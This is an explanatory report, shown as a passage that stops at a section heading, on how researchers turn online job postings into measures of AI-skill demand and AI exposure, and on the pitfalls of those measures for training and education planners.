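# AI and the demand for labour: what job postings show, and what they can tell training and education policy

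## What is a job-posting study, and what can it be asked?

A job-posting study uses online job advertisements as data. Researchers gather the advertisements, often hundreds of millions of them, use software to pick out what each employer asked for, and count the results by occupation, place and month. Economists have used these counts to study how employers raise their requirements in recessions, how skills differ between firms, and how firms recruit for artificial intelligence (AI). Colleges and public employment agencies use the counts to decide which courses to offer and what to teach in them.

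People now use job postings to study two questions about AI. The first is how many employers want workers who can build or use AI systems, and the second is how AI is affecting employers' demand for everybody else. The answers can point in opposite directions, and they are easy to confuse because both come from the same advertisements.

### One posting, field by field

Here is an invented posting of an ordinary kind:

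> **Customer insights analyst**, Tarn Valley Foods, Columbus, Ohio (two days a week from home). You will forecast weekly sales, present the results to regional managers and help build machine-learning models that predict returned orders. You need SQL, Python and two years' experience. We prefer a bachelor's degree in a quantitative subject. $68,000–$79,000 a year.

A researcher turns it into a row of data.

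| Field | Words in the posting | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Customer insights analyst | The nearest standard occupation, here market research analyst |
| Employer | Tarn Valley Foods | The firm's name, and through it the industry |
| Place | Columbus, Ohio; partly from home | City and state, sometimes a mark for remote work |
| Skills | SQL, Python, machine learning, forecasting, presenting | Every phrase that matches a skills taxonomy, a fixed list of named skills |
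| Degree | Bachelor's preferred | Bachelor's, ideally with a note that it is a preference |
| Experience | Two years | A minimum of two years |
| Pay | $68,000–$79,000 | The range, or its midpoint of $73,500 |

Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, used a set of free software tools to do this for more than 155 million US advertisements. From a real advertisement for a barista in Washington, D.C., the tools extracted an occupation code, the employer's name, pay of $20 an hour, and tasks such as serving hot drinks and restocking shelves.

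Small choices at this stage can change a study's results considerably. Lightcast, a company that sells posting data, counts a posting as an AI job if it includes at least one of the more than 350 AI skills on its list (Magrini, 2025, *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*). Under a rule like this, the job at Tarn Valley Foods counts as an AI job because the posting includes the phrase "machine-learning models", though the analyst may spend most of the week on sales forecasts. If the manager had left the phrase out, the same job would not have counted.

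It also helps to separate the requirements a candidate must meet from the tasks the hire will do. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements, catalogues the two separately. In the invented posting, Python and the two years' experience are requirements, while forecasting and presenting are tasks. Employers tend to raise their requirements when applicants are plentiful and relax them when applicants are scarce, even for an unchanged job title. So if Tarn Valley Foods requires a degree next year, it may have more applicants for the same work.

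### Postings, vacancies, hires and jobs

A job posting records what an employer asked for, but it does not prove that a vacancy exists, that anyone filled it, or that the firm employs more people than before.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts vacancies, which it calls job openings, through a monthly survey of about 21,000 business and government establishments. Its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines a job as open only if a specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Employment is the number of people on the payroll. Hires are all additions to the payroll, and separations are all departures, whether people quit, lose their jobs or retire. The survey counts hires and separations over the whole month, but openings only on its last business day. A café that advertises on the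 3rd and has its new barista at work by the 20th therefore adds one to the month's hires and nothing to its openings.

The number of postings can be lower or higher than the number of vacancies. The Washington barista advertisement covered several cafés, so one posting stood for several vacancies. Conversely, an employer who posts the same text in thirty cities adds thirty postings to the data of Chen and colleagues, whose 752.6 million advertisements contain only 116 million distinct descriptions. They call their totals advertised demand because a re-post may not be a new vacancy. An advertisement in March for a graduate scheme that begins in September is a posting, but it does not meet the official 30-day condition for a vacancy. Some employers also advertise positions they never intend to fill. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*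 (Beech, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that put such "ghost" postings at 18 to 22 percent of online listings. Jobs that employers fill through referrals, word of mouth or internal promotion may never appear online.

Readers most often go wrong when they draw conclusions about employment from vacancies. Employment changes by hires minus separations, and in a normal month the two nearly cancel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts both US hires and separations in November 2025 at 5.1 million, so total employment barely changed, even though 7.1 million jobs were open at the end of the month.

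Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff. Thirty leave each month, and the firm advertises thirty jobs to replace them. Then the economy becomes uncertain, more workers stay in their jobs, and only twenty leave each month. The firm now advertises twenty jobs instead of thirty, so its postings have fallen by a third, but it still employs 1,000 people.

A second firm of the same size also loses thirty people a month, but replaces only twenty of them because software now does part of the work. Its postings also fall by a third, and after a year it employs 880 people. Someone who sees only the postings cannot tell the two firms apart, and for the first month or two their payrolls look nearly identical too. Postings may still give an early sign of changing demand, because dismissing and replacing workers is costly and an employer whose needs change may well start by altering whom it recruits. Chen and colleagues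 offer this argument as a motive for their work but do not test it.

### AI skills and AI exposure

Researchers measure demand for AI skills mostly by counting. They choose a list of skills, count the postings that mention at least one, and divide by the total number of postings. The same method works, with a different list, for green skills, meaning those tied to environmental protection or low-carbon production. The question is simple, but people can disagree about which skills belong on the list and how to match the words in postings to it.

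The effect of AI on demand for all workers is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how many jobs employers would have advertised without AI. Suppose a city has 1,000 postings in one year, of which 10 name an AI skill, and 900 the next year, of which 18 do. Postings that name an AI skill have risen by 80 percent, while the others have fallen from 990 to 882, or about 11 percent. Headlines about booming AI jobs and vanishing jobs would both be accurate, but the figures don't show whether AI contributed to the fall, which interest rates might explain entirely.

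Researchers usually compare occupations by their AI exposure, which is the degree to which AI can do, or is observed doing, an occupation's tasks. Exposure is easily confused with AI skills. A translator's job can be highly exposed without requiring AI skills, whereas a machine-learning engineer's job requires them.

A translation agency may advertise for fluent Portuguese, legal vocabulary and attention to detail, none of which is an AI skill. But the translator's work is highly exposed to AI, because current systems can draft translations very quickly. A machine-learning engineer builds AI systems, so the advertisement will list many AI skills. The engineer's work is also exposed, because AI can write much of the code. A roofer's job scores low on both demand for AI skills and exposure to AI, so the two measures are not opposite ends of one scale.

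Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measure an occupation's exposure to AI using a rule that goes back to a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. For each task, they ask whether a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system could do this unaided, one half if it would need extra software, links to a company's own systems, or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if the time cannot be halved. They then average the scores, weighting each task by its estimated share of working time.

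Suppose a translator spends 60 percent of the week drafting (scored 1), 20 percent checking terms against a client's private database (scored 0.5) and 20 percent meeting clients (scored 0). The translator's exposure is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.7. It would be 0.6 if the database work scored 0, and 0.8 if it scored 1. Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right score for such tasks can't be determined from any data, and they find that whether their index shows more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 study depends on the score chosen.

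An exposure of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of translators will lose their jobs. Mouchel and colleagues state that exposure does not measure displacement or adoption, or forecast wages. The 2023 study gave general paediatricians a score of 48 percent, and few people would take that as a prediction that about half of them will lose their jobs. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise most exposure measures for assessing whether automation is technically feasible while leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast it happens.

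Some researchers avoid part of this problem by measuring how people actually use AI. They match people's conversations with an AI system to lists of occupational tasks, but the data cover only one company's platform. A translator who works all day with a specialised translation product would not appear in the records of a general chatbot.

Researchers can use exposure scores to compare postings for more and less exposed occupations. If postings for translators fell much further than postings for roofers after capable chatbots arrived, AI may be the cause, but something else may have hit translators harder over the same months.

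Economists usually report such changes in log points. A change in log points is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithm of the number of postings after the change and the natural logarithm of the number before. A fall of 9 log points multiplies the number of postings by e to the power −0.09, or 0.914, which is a fall of 8.6 percent. A rise of 9 log points is a rise of 9.4 percent. Small changes in log points are close to percentage changes, but a fall of 50 log points is a fall of 39 percent.

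Log points are useful because they can be added and subtracted directly. If translator postings fall by 20 log points and roofer postings by 11, the gap is 9, which means translator postings have fallen by 8.6 percent relative to roofer postings. The comparison measures only this relative fall, not the total change in demand. Demand for both occupations fell in this example, and AI could have affected both.

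### Why training planners turned to postings

People who plan training need to know which skills employers want, and official statistics are poorly suited to showing this. In the United States, federal law requires each state to describe the knowledge, skills and abilities that employers need in its in-demand industries and occupations. The official vacancy survey is monthly, but as Beech points out, it has no detail by occupation, let alone by skill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. These projections are useful for planning courses but were never meant to track the pace of AI-driven change.

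The standard source for skills is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It holds data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 statements of the tasks people do in them. Most measures of AI exposure start from these task statements. Workforce boards and colleges also use the database when they decide what training to pay for.

O\*NET data is slow to collect. Staff sample businesses, persuade a contact at each one to take part, and have that person hand questionnaires to randomly chosen employees. Response rates have been falling, and the programme has been turning more to outside experts in each occupation. Trained analysts, not workers, rate skills and abilities. Meisenbacher and colleagues found an average of only 71 responses per occupation, and some data in a recent release dated from 2006.

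O\*NET's release history suggests that resurveying every occupation takes longer than the five years sometimes assumed. According to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, the main yearly releases from 24.0 to 30.0 each brought new task ratings for between 78 and 100 occupations. At that rate, a full round of 923 takes nine to twelve years. For the August 2026 release, however, O\*NET's *What's New?* lists 208 occupations with new data from workers and experts. If the programme can keep up that pace, a full round would take about four and a half years.

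Official counts can make O\*NET look more current than it is. O\*NET reports that it updated all 923 occupations every year from 2022 to 2025, but this includes updates of any kind. Many of them come from job postings, which the programme now uses to refresh its lists of software skills and job titles. The survey-based core changes less. Chen and colleagues observe that the task list for computer programmers changed little between the 2015 and 2026 releases, although programmers' actual work changed a great deal over that period.

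Job postings offer current, local detail. The National Labor Exchange, a database run by state workforce agencies and an employers' association, adds new postings daily. Each has a location and usually an occupation, and many name particular software, certificates and skills. A college in Ohio can look up what employers within commuting distance asked for last month, whereas O\*NET has one national profile per occupation. Commercial databases offer more ready-made detail, but they contain errors that outsiders find hard to check.

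Job postings have gaps that matter particularly for training. Magrini, whose employer has good reason to promote the data, concedes that firms may not yet know what to ask for, may add buzzwords, or may consider AI skills too ordinary to mention. Firms may also retrain their existing staff and advertise nothing. This last gap is a problem for planners, because a company teaching AI to 500 existing employees has a large need for training that doesn't appear in postings.

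Job postings may also be more useful for deciding what to teach than for deciding how many people to train. *New Data Sources and Opportunities for Forecasting Labor Demand and Skills Mix* (2023) concludes that postings would be difficult to build into the official projections of employment by occupation, which start from industries, but have considerable value for tracking how skills, tasks and knowledge change within occupations. On that view, a college should be wary of using postings to decide how many places to offer on its accounting course, but has better grounds for using them to choose which software to teach.

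## How is an advertisement turned into a measure of skill demand?

A data company or statistical office produces a figure such as "2 percent of postings mention AI skills" in five steps. It collects advertisements from the web, removes duplicates, assigns each remaining posting to an occupation, searches its text for skills on a list and calculates the share of postings that mention them. It has to choose the rules for each step, so two careful organisations can get different figures from the same advertisements.

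### Collecting postings and removing copies

Many studies of the US labour market use data from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2016), used nearly 100 million of its postings from 2007 and 2010–2015, when the company was collecting from some 40,000 job boards and company websites. Lightcast now reports more than 220,000 current and past sources in its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. The job site Indeed counts the advertisements that appear on its own site. Revelio Labs combines postings with more than 100 million professional profiles, which according to its *RPLS Methodology* cover roughly two-thirds of employed people in the United States. Its customers can therefore compare what firms advertise with who joins and leaves them.

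Europe has a public source of data on online job advertisements, run by Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Cedefop began testing the approach in 2015. Cedefop and Eurostat's *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements* (2025) explains that experts in each country search for job portals, judge how popular and stable each one is, and compare its mix of occupations with the national labour force survey. The system takes in the better-ranked portals first. Statisticians get new data every quarter, and Eurostat's *WIH* still describes the statistics based on them as experimental.

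The same job often appears on several sites, so Lightcast removes duplicates, which make up as much as 80 percent of the advertisements it collects. It treats advertisements on different sites as one posting if they share a job title, company and location and appear within 60 days of the first. In Lightcast's example, an employer who posts the same advertisement every day for a year on different sites adds six postings to the data.

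The European system identifies duplicates by matching the description and location, along with details such as reference numbers. Suppose a hospital advertises for a nurse on one site and, a week later, on another with the text rewritten. Lightcast's rule would count these as one posting, while the European rule might count them as two, which would be correct if the hospital wanted a second nurse.

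Researchers must also choose whether to count new postings or active ones. A posting that stays online from January to March counts as new only in January but as active in all three months. If employers take longer to fill AI jobs than other jobs, AI jobs will make up a larger share of active postings than of new ones.

### Assigning occupations and finding skills

Software assigns each advertisement an occupation, mainly from the job title. Lightcast applies rules written by its staff and uses a statistical model only when no rule fits. The European system compares the title with an official list of more than 400 occupations and uses a model if it finds no match.

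Cedefop and Eurostat tested how often their system chose the right occupation in samples from five countries, and whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do better.

| Country | Correct with existing method | Correct with language models |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 94% | 96% |
| Italy | 70% | 75% |
| Germany | 67% | 78% |
| Spain | 66% | 81% |
| Finland | 46% | 63% |

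Asking a language model directly about each advertisement would have taken about three seconds, or more than nine years for 100 million advertisements processed one at a time. The team instead used the models to convert every advertisement and every occupation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then looked for the closest pairs. The test may overstate how well the language models perform, because experts built it by judging labels that language models had suggested.

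A posting assigned to the wrong occupation still counts towards the national total, so these mistakes do not change the overall share of AI postings, but they do affect comparisons between occupations. If the mistakes are random, they make occupations look more alike, so a real difference between exposed and unexposed jobs will seem smaller. Mistakes about place cause similar trouble for local planners. When an advertisement lists several cities, Lightcast records only the first, so a driving job open in London, Logan and Mount Gilead, all in Ohio, counts only for London.

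The next step is to find the skills. For the data that Hershbein and Kahn used, the software searched for keywords and their common variants, so "team work" and "ability to work as a team" counted as the same skill. Lightcast's current software also uses the surrounding words, for example to decide whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. It finds an average of 13 skills per posting.

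The European system matches advertisements against ESCO, an EU taxonomy with about 13,500 skill terms. It finds far more of those terms in English advertisements than in Croatian, Lithuanian or Slovenian ones. Cedefop and Eurostat attribute the gap partly to employers describing skills more fully in some languages, and partly to vocabulary lists and software that work best in English. A low skill count in Slovenia is therefore weak evidence that Slovenian employers want fewer skills.

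Employers also leave out skills they take for granted. An advertisement for a software developer, for example, may not mention using a computer. A person who knows the occupation would assume that skill, but no method can recover it from the text alone.

### Asking for AI skills or working in the AI sector

A bottom-up definition of an AI job is based on what the job requires, while a top-down definition is based on whether the employer belongs to the AI sector. The top-down definition includes a receptionist at a company that sells AI software but excludes the analyst at Tarn Valley Foods, who will help build machine-learning models. The bottom-up definition does the opposite.

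The bottom-up definition is usually more useful to a college deciding what to teach, because the analyst needs training in machine learning and the receptionist does not. O'Kane (2024) calls it a "basket-of-skills" approach and lists the Stanford AI Index, an annual report on the field, among its users. Researchers studying pay in British AI and green jobs have also used this definition.

The bottom-up definition depends heavily on what the list includes. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), the AI Index series includes robotics, so an advertisement for a technician who maintains warehouse robots may count as an AI job. A list can also miss relevant jobs. Cedefop and Eurostat found that advertisements for plainly green occupations, such as environmental engineer, sometimes mention no green skill because the job title already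 implies it.

Cedefop and Eurostat also measure the share of green or digital skills in postings by dividing the number of such skills by the total number of skills found. The Tarn Valley Foods posting names five skills, one of which, machine learning, is on the AI list. If one mention is enough, it counts fully as an AI posting, even though AI makes up only 20 percent of its skills.

A keyword search can confuse the two definitions. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears both in "you will build artificial intelligence tools" and in "we are an artificial intelligence company looking for a receptionist". A language model that reads the whole advertisement can in principle distinguish the two. Cedefop and Eurostat have been cautious about using language models on all their data, because costs are hard to predict and results may vary over time and between languages. When they used one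 to screen possible new skill terms, experts accepted about 3,200 of the 4,500 terms it let through and rejected the rest, nearly three in ten.

### From counts to a share

Suppose a researcher collects 1,250 postings in a region and finds that 250 are duplicates. Of the 1,000 left, 600 are for professional jobs, and 3 percent of those, or 18, list an AI skill. The other 400 are for jobs such as driving, cooking and care work, and 0.5 percent of those, or 2, list one. That makes 20 AI postings out of 1,000, or 2.0 percent.

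Leaving the duplicates in might not have changed the share. If 5 of the 250 duplicates named an AI skill, the share would have been 25 out of 1,250, which is also 2.0 percent. But if employers spread their AI postings over more sites than their other postings, so that 10 of the duplicates named an AI skill, the share would have been 30 out of 1,250, or 2.4 percent.

Now suppose professional jobs make up 60 percent of the postings but only 40 percent of vacancies in official surveys. The researcher can reweight the postings by giving each group its official share, which yields 0.4 × 3 percent plus 0.6 × 0.5 percent, or 1.5 percent. The original figure of 2.0 percent was a third too high.

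This error can cancel out when the researcher compares two years. If the AI share rises by half in both groups, to 4.5 and 0.75 percent, the unweighted figure goes from 2.0 to 3.0 percent and the reweighted one from 1.5 to 2.25 percent. Both grow by 50 percent, although the unweighted figure rises by more percentage points.

The error does not cancel out if the mix of postings changes. Suppose more cafés and haulage firms start to advertise online, so only 400 of next year's 1,000 postings are for professional jobs. The unweighted share falls from 2.0 to 1.5 percent even though no employer has changed what it asks for, and reweighting removes this false fall.

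Reweighting cannot correct for differences within a group. If employers fill many professional jobs by word of mouth, and those jobs rarely need AI skills, then 3 percent is too high for professional jobs as a whole, and so is the reweighted figure.

Suitable weights can also be hard to find. The US vacancy survey has no detail by occupation, so researchers often use employment figures instead. Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), in *Burning Glass Technologies’ data use in policy-relevant analysis*, compared postings with official employment by occupation and proposed weights based on the comparison. Such weights correct for occupations in which employers rarely advertise online, but they give too little weight to vacancies in occupations with high turnover. Waiters, for example, change jobs more often than judges, so waiting has more vacancies per worker.

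### How well postings represent vacancies

Hershbein and Kahn found that postings over-represented occupations and industries that require more skill, but that the mix was fairly stable from year to year and the trends followed official sources reasonably closely. This supports comparisons over time, at least up to 2015. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, a later OECD check of Lightcast data in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, found that postings matched official vacancies considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. A planner can therefore trust the split of postings between regions more than the split between occupations, such as nurses and builders.

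A count of job postings can match the official total of job openings without representing all kinds of jobs well. Lightcast reports that since 2013 its monthly count has averaged 99.1 percent of the official US count. Yet the Atlanta Fed's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) cites estimates that employers post only about 60 to 70 percent of vacancies online. Both can be true because the official survey counts openings on one day, while a month's postings include jobs that employers have already filled by that day and jobs that never existed. Too many postings of one kind can offset too few of another, and Lightcast says its data may under-represent construction and food preparation.

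Some hiring never involves a posting. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* cites research on the official survey showing that more than 40 percent of hires are at establishments that reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. Some of those establishments will have advertised and hired within the month, so the figure does not measure hiring without advertisements. Still, it suggests that a large part of hiring is hard to detect from vacancy counts.

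Leythienne and Homa (2025), statisticians at Eurostat, concluded in *Covering gaps in job vacancy statistics using OJAs* that analysts can use shares of advertisements but not absolute numbers. They compared European advertisements with official figures for employees and vacancies. The ranking of occupations by advertisements per employee was stable from 2019 to 2023, but the results for some occupations were implausible, and the two statisticians considered leaving out schoolteachers.

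An occupation's share of postings can rise even if its number of postings does not, because shares must add up to 100 percent. Cedefop reports that vocational occupations rose from less than 33 percent of EU postings in 2022 to more than 36 percent in early 2025. A fall in other postings could produce such a rise. If 330 of 1,000 postings are vocational, and the other 670 fall to 587, the vocational share rises to 36 percent. In that case, a training planner who added places on vocational courses because of the larger share would be responding to a fall in demand for other workers.

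### Company profiles, new skill names and missing pay

When few postings name an AI skill, a rare mistake can greatly change the measured AI share. Suppose 5 of the 20 AI postings in the example mention AI only in a standard paragraph about the company. They make up 0.5 percent of all postings, but no longer counting them as AI postings cuts the AI share from 2.0 to 1.5 percent.

Cedefop and Eurostat had this problem with green skills, because many advertisements describe the company's environmental mission, so they searched only the text about skills. Commercial data companies do not publish their error rates, as Work Shift points out, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a published AI share comes from company profiles. The error would cancel in comparisons over time if firms mentioned AI in their profiles at a constant rate. That seems unlikely in years when many companies have wanted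 to present themselves as users of AI, so the growth in AI postings may be somewhat exaggerated.

Skill lists also change as new technology appears. Lightcast reclassifies its entire collection every month. When it added "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it searched for the skill in all its old postings as well. This avoids the jump in measured demand that would appear if a new list were applied only to new postings. However, a researcher who downloads the 2022 data today may get a different AI share from one who downloaded them in 2023, so two studies of the same year can have different results without an error in either.

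Applying the same list of skill names to every year can still give a misleading comparison. If the list includes current names for a skill but not the names employers used ten years ago, demand will seem to have grown when only the wording has changed. Lightcast tries to avoid this by including older names.

Cedefop and Eurostat checked such lists for gaps. They took common skills that their system found in English advertisements but not in those in another language, and asked experts to review the vocabulary. The experts proposed improvements in 1,904 of 2,932 cases, or 65 percent. However, the team had selected these cases as likely problems, and in most languages the new terms amounted to less than 1 percent of the skills already found. The gaps matter much more for a study of one skill in one language than for a count of all skills.

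Many postings do not state pay, and Lightcast does not estimate the missing figures. Any study of advertised pay therefore covers only employers who chose to publish it or were legally required to. If a state passes a law requiring publication, average advertised pay can change suddenly because different firms are now in the data. Comparing AI postings with other postings removes this problem only if employers are equally likely to publish pay in both.

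Even when an advertisement states the pay, Lightcast's annual figure can overstate what a part-time worker would earn, because it converts hourly pay using each country's standard working hours. At 2,080 hours a year, a barista on $20 an hour appears to earn $41,600, but someone who works 20 hours a week would earn half of that.

### Postings without intent to hire

If about a fifth of online listings are "ghost" postings, as the analysis that Beech cites suggests, then about 200 of the 1,000 postings in the example have no real vacancy behind them. If 4 of the 20 AI postings are among those 200, the AI share of real vacancies is still 2 percent. But employers might advertise for scarce AI specialists mainly to find out who is available, which would make ghost postings more common among AI jobs. If 12 of the 20 are ghost postings, the share falls to 8 out of 800, or 1 percent.

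A constant rate of ghost postings would cancel out in comparisons over time. But the rate may be changing, because AI has made postings much easier to write. In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) studied what happened when a large online marketplace for remote work, such as programming and design, offered employers AI help with writing postings.

The experiment covered 181,962 newly registered employers who were about to write their first posting between 7 June and 20 July 2023. The marketplace randomly assigned them either to write their postings as usual or to have the option of using a language model. Employers with this option could describe the job in a sentence or two and receive a full draft, including a list of skills, which they could edit. Three-quarters of the postings in this group started from an AI draft, and employers made few changes to the drafts. The similarity between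 draft and final posting averaged 0.89, where 1 means identical.

| Outcome | Without AI offer | With AI offer |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who published a posting, per 1,000 | 248 | 304 |
| Minutes spent writing | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Median length in words | 56 | 88 |
| Applications per posting | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Postings that led to a hire within 14 days | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Employers who made a hire, per 1,000 | 48 | 48 |

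The offer of AI help led to 56 more postings per 1,000 employers but no more hires. Someone who saw only the postings would have concluded that demand for workers had risen by more than a fifth.

Wiles and Horton suggest two reasons. The first is that some of the extra postings came from employers who cared less about hiring. Employers in the AI group contacted fewer applicants, an average of 1.35 per posting compared with 1.60, although their applicants were no worse by the marketplace's own measure of quality. The second is that some employers who would have described the job carefully accepted a more generic draft. Postings in the AI group were more similar to one another, and so were their applicant pools.

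In their model, a generic posting can reduce hiring. The employer will consider only applicants whose skills lie within a distance *m* of what the job needs. A careful posting attracts *N* applicants spread evenly over a range γ on either side of the job's needs, so the chance of at least one suitable applicant is 1 − (1 − *m*/γ)^*N*. A careless posting widens the range to ργ, where ρ is greater than 1, which lowers that chance. An AI draft reduces ρ but leaves it above 1.

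Suppose a job posting draws ten applicants. If the posting is careful, each applicant has a 10 percent chance of being suitable, and the chance that at least one is suitable is 65 percent. These figures fall to 5 and 40 percent if the posting is careless, and to 7 and 52 percent if AI drafted it. AI therefore helps an employer who would have been careless but harms one who would have been careful and now relies on the draft. In the model, making it easier to post a job also brings in employers who gain little from hiring and often decide not to hire even when someone suitable applies.

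The AI drafts also changed the skills in the postings. Software postings listed an average of 4.77 skills in the AI group and 4.47 in the other group. For administrative postings, the averages were 4.40 and 4.84. The extra jobs that employers advertised may explain some of these differences, but the drafts probably explain some too, because the language model supplied the initial list of skills. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives the example of an employer who needs a programmer with four years' experience in Python and Julia, but gets a draft asking for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. A skill count based on that draft would miss both languages.

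A later version of the paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), reports similar results. 19 percent more employers posted jobs, but matches did not increase. It estimates that each posting cost jobseekers and others six times as much as the employer saved in writing time. Wiles told MIT Sloan that applicants used to take a long, detailed posting as a sign that the employer was serious, but that because of AI, length and detail no longer indicate this.

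The effect is probably smaller for established employers. Only about 25 percent of first-time employers on the marketplace finished a posting they had started, compared with 92 percent of those who had posted before, so AI had far more room to raise completion among newcomers. A hospital with its own recruitment department is unlikely to advertise a fifth more nursing jobs because each posting takes four minutes less to write, but it may well let AI write the list of skills.

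If employers have increasingly used AI to draft postings since 2023, the number of postings per hire may have risen just as researchers are looking for signs that AI has reduced demand. Posting counts would then understate any real fall in demand. Comparing occupations would solve the problem only if employers in all of them had adopted the tools at the same pace. Firms hiring office workers may have started earlier than firms hiring roofers, and office occupations are also among those most exposed to AI.

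## How much demand is there for AI skills and for green skills?

In 2025, about one in forty US job postings listed an AI skill. During the 2010s, about one in a hundred listed a skill that helps to cut carbon emissions. Other counts are far higher. Nearly one in ten UK postings now mentions AI, and by one definition a fifth of workers in rich countries are in green occupations. The figures differ mostly because researchers count different things.

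### AI postings by country

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares countries using Lightcast data. Singapore led in 2025, with AI skills in 4.7 percent of job postings, followed by Hong Kong at 3.5 percent, Luxembourg at 3.4 and Spain at 3.3. Canada had 3.0 percent, the United States 2.6, the United Kingdom 1.9, Germany 1.1 and France 1.0. The share reached a new peak in most countries.

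Levels were much lower a few years earlier. *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* found that AI postings made up less than 1 percent of all postings between 2019 and 2022, despite rapid growth. Most of these postings came from information technology and professional services, and employers asked most often for machine learning skills.

Changes to Lightcast's skill list may account for some of the growth since then. The latest changes, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), added 24 skills and a new group of skills for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. But skills in the new group appear in only 0.23 percent of US postings. Even if none of those postings named another AI skill, the share of US postings that name an AI skill would still be 2.3 percent without them.

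Indeed has newer figures and uses a broader measure. Its research group, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), found that 9.4 percent of UK postings mentioned AI or related tools at the end of June 2026, up from about 2 percent in 2023 (The Decoder, *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*, 2026). In the United States, the share was nearly 5 percent at the end of February (Indeed Hiring Lab, *Job seeker searches for AI roles have grown*, 2026). It had reached one in ten in Ireland by early 2026 (Irish Tech News, *Indeed 2026 Trends Report*, 2026) and 11.7 percent in India by September 2025 (TechObserver.in, *AI job ads in India hit record share, Indeed data show*). Poleg's *AI job postings by country* (2026) charts the same measure up to the end of July 2026 and shows it rising in every country selected, with the highest share in Canada.

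Demand for AI skills has not risen steadily. *AI skills and capabilities in Canada*, an OECD working paper that covers more than 12 million postings from 2018 to 2023, found that demand grew to a peak in 2021, then slowed in 2022 and 2023. Demand for some specialised skills, such as machine learning and the processing of human language, still expanded considerably between 2018 and 2023. The US series from Indeed Hiring Lab follows a similar pattern. It rose from mid-2020 to early 2022, when employers were hiring data scientists and machine-learning specialists, and fell as that hiring declined. It began rising again in mid-2023 as employers started to ask for skills in generative AI, which produces text and images. A Canadian college that planned a course in 2021 might have had its first graduates during the slump, and would have missed the recovery if it had cancelled the course in 2023.

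The share of postings that mention AI can also reach a record when their number does not. At the end of 2025, a record 4.2 percent of US postings on Indeed mentioned AI, but the number of such postings was still below its early-2022 peak. The share was higher because employers were posting fewer jobs of other kinds. The effect is larger in the United Kingdom. In spring 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab put postings that mention AI at 127 percent above their pre-pandemic level and all postings at 27 percent below theirs. This means the share of postings that mention AI had tripled, although their number had only a little more than doubled.

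Growth rates can also mislead when they are reported without the level. Zulkifli (2026), in *Iklan jawatan berkaitan AI di Malaysia melonjak lebih 10 kali ganda*, reports that Malaysian advertisements with an AI term rose more than tenfold between January 2024 and October 2026. That could mean a rise from 1 to 10 percent of all advertisements, or from 0.1 to 1 percent. According to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*, AI-related postings on the Australian recruitment platform Employment Hero rose by 608 percent in a year, but they still made up only 1.1 percent of new listings.

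### Why one count gives 1.9 percent and another 9.4

The UK figures of 1.9 and 9.4 percent differ partly because the AI Index and Indeed identify AI postings differently. The AI Index uses a Lightcast list of more than 300 skills, such as neural networks and natural language processing. Indeed counts a posting if it contains any of a long list of terms, one of which is simply "AI".

Suppose Tarn Valley Foods writes three versions of an advertisement for an analyst. "You will help build machine-learning models" counts under both measures. "We are an AI-first food company" counts under Indeed's measure but should not count as a skill. "We use AI to review applications" also counts under Indeed's measure, though it describes the recruiter's work, not the analyst's.

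Indeed Hiring Lab has measured how often job postings mention AI for different reasons. It searched several hundred thousand US postings published between July 2024 and June 2025 for 591 terms, then used software to group the text around each match by theme. In 52 percent of the postings that mentioned AI, the employer wanted someone to build AI systems or use them directly. About 14 percent mentioned AI as a recruiting tool, and roughly a quarter gave too little context to tell. Nearly 74 percent used the bare term "AI", while only 2 percent named ChatGPT.

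If the same proportions held in the United Kingdom, about 4.9 percent of postings would be for someone to build or use AI, still more than twice the AI Index figure. Timing must explain some of the remaining gap, since the AI Index covers 2025 and the Indeed figure is for mid-2026, after further rapid growth. The two figures also come from different sets of job advertisements.

The AI Index does not count only specialists either. Its largest group of skills in the United States is "artificial intelligence", found in 1.7 percent of all postings, and its list includes ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which many office workers use. The narrower measure is a better guide to demand for people who build AI systems, but it also includes demand for other workers.

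Employers may also mention AI because the law requires it. Wilson (2026), in *Ontario*, reported in July that the share of Ontario postings that mention AI had tripled. Since January 2026, the province's Working for Workers Four Act has required employers with 25 or more staff to state in public postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. A hospital could include this statement in an advertisement for a cleaner without requiring any AI skills. These statements may therefore account for part of Ontario's rise and part of Canada's lead on the Indeed measure.

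### Which jobs and employers ask for AI

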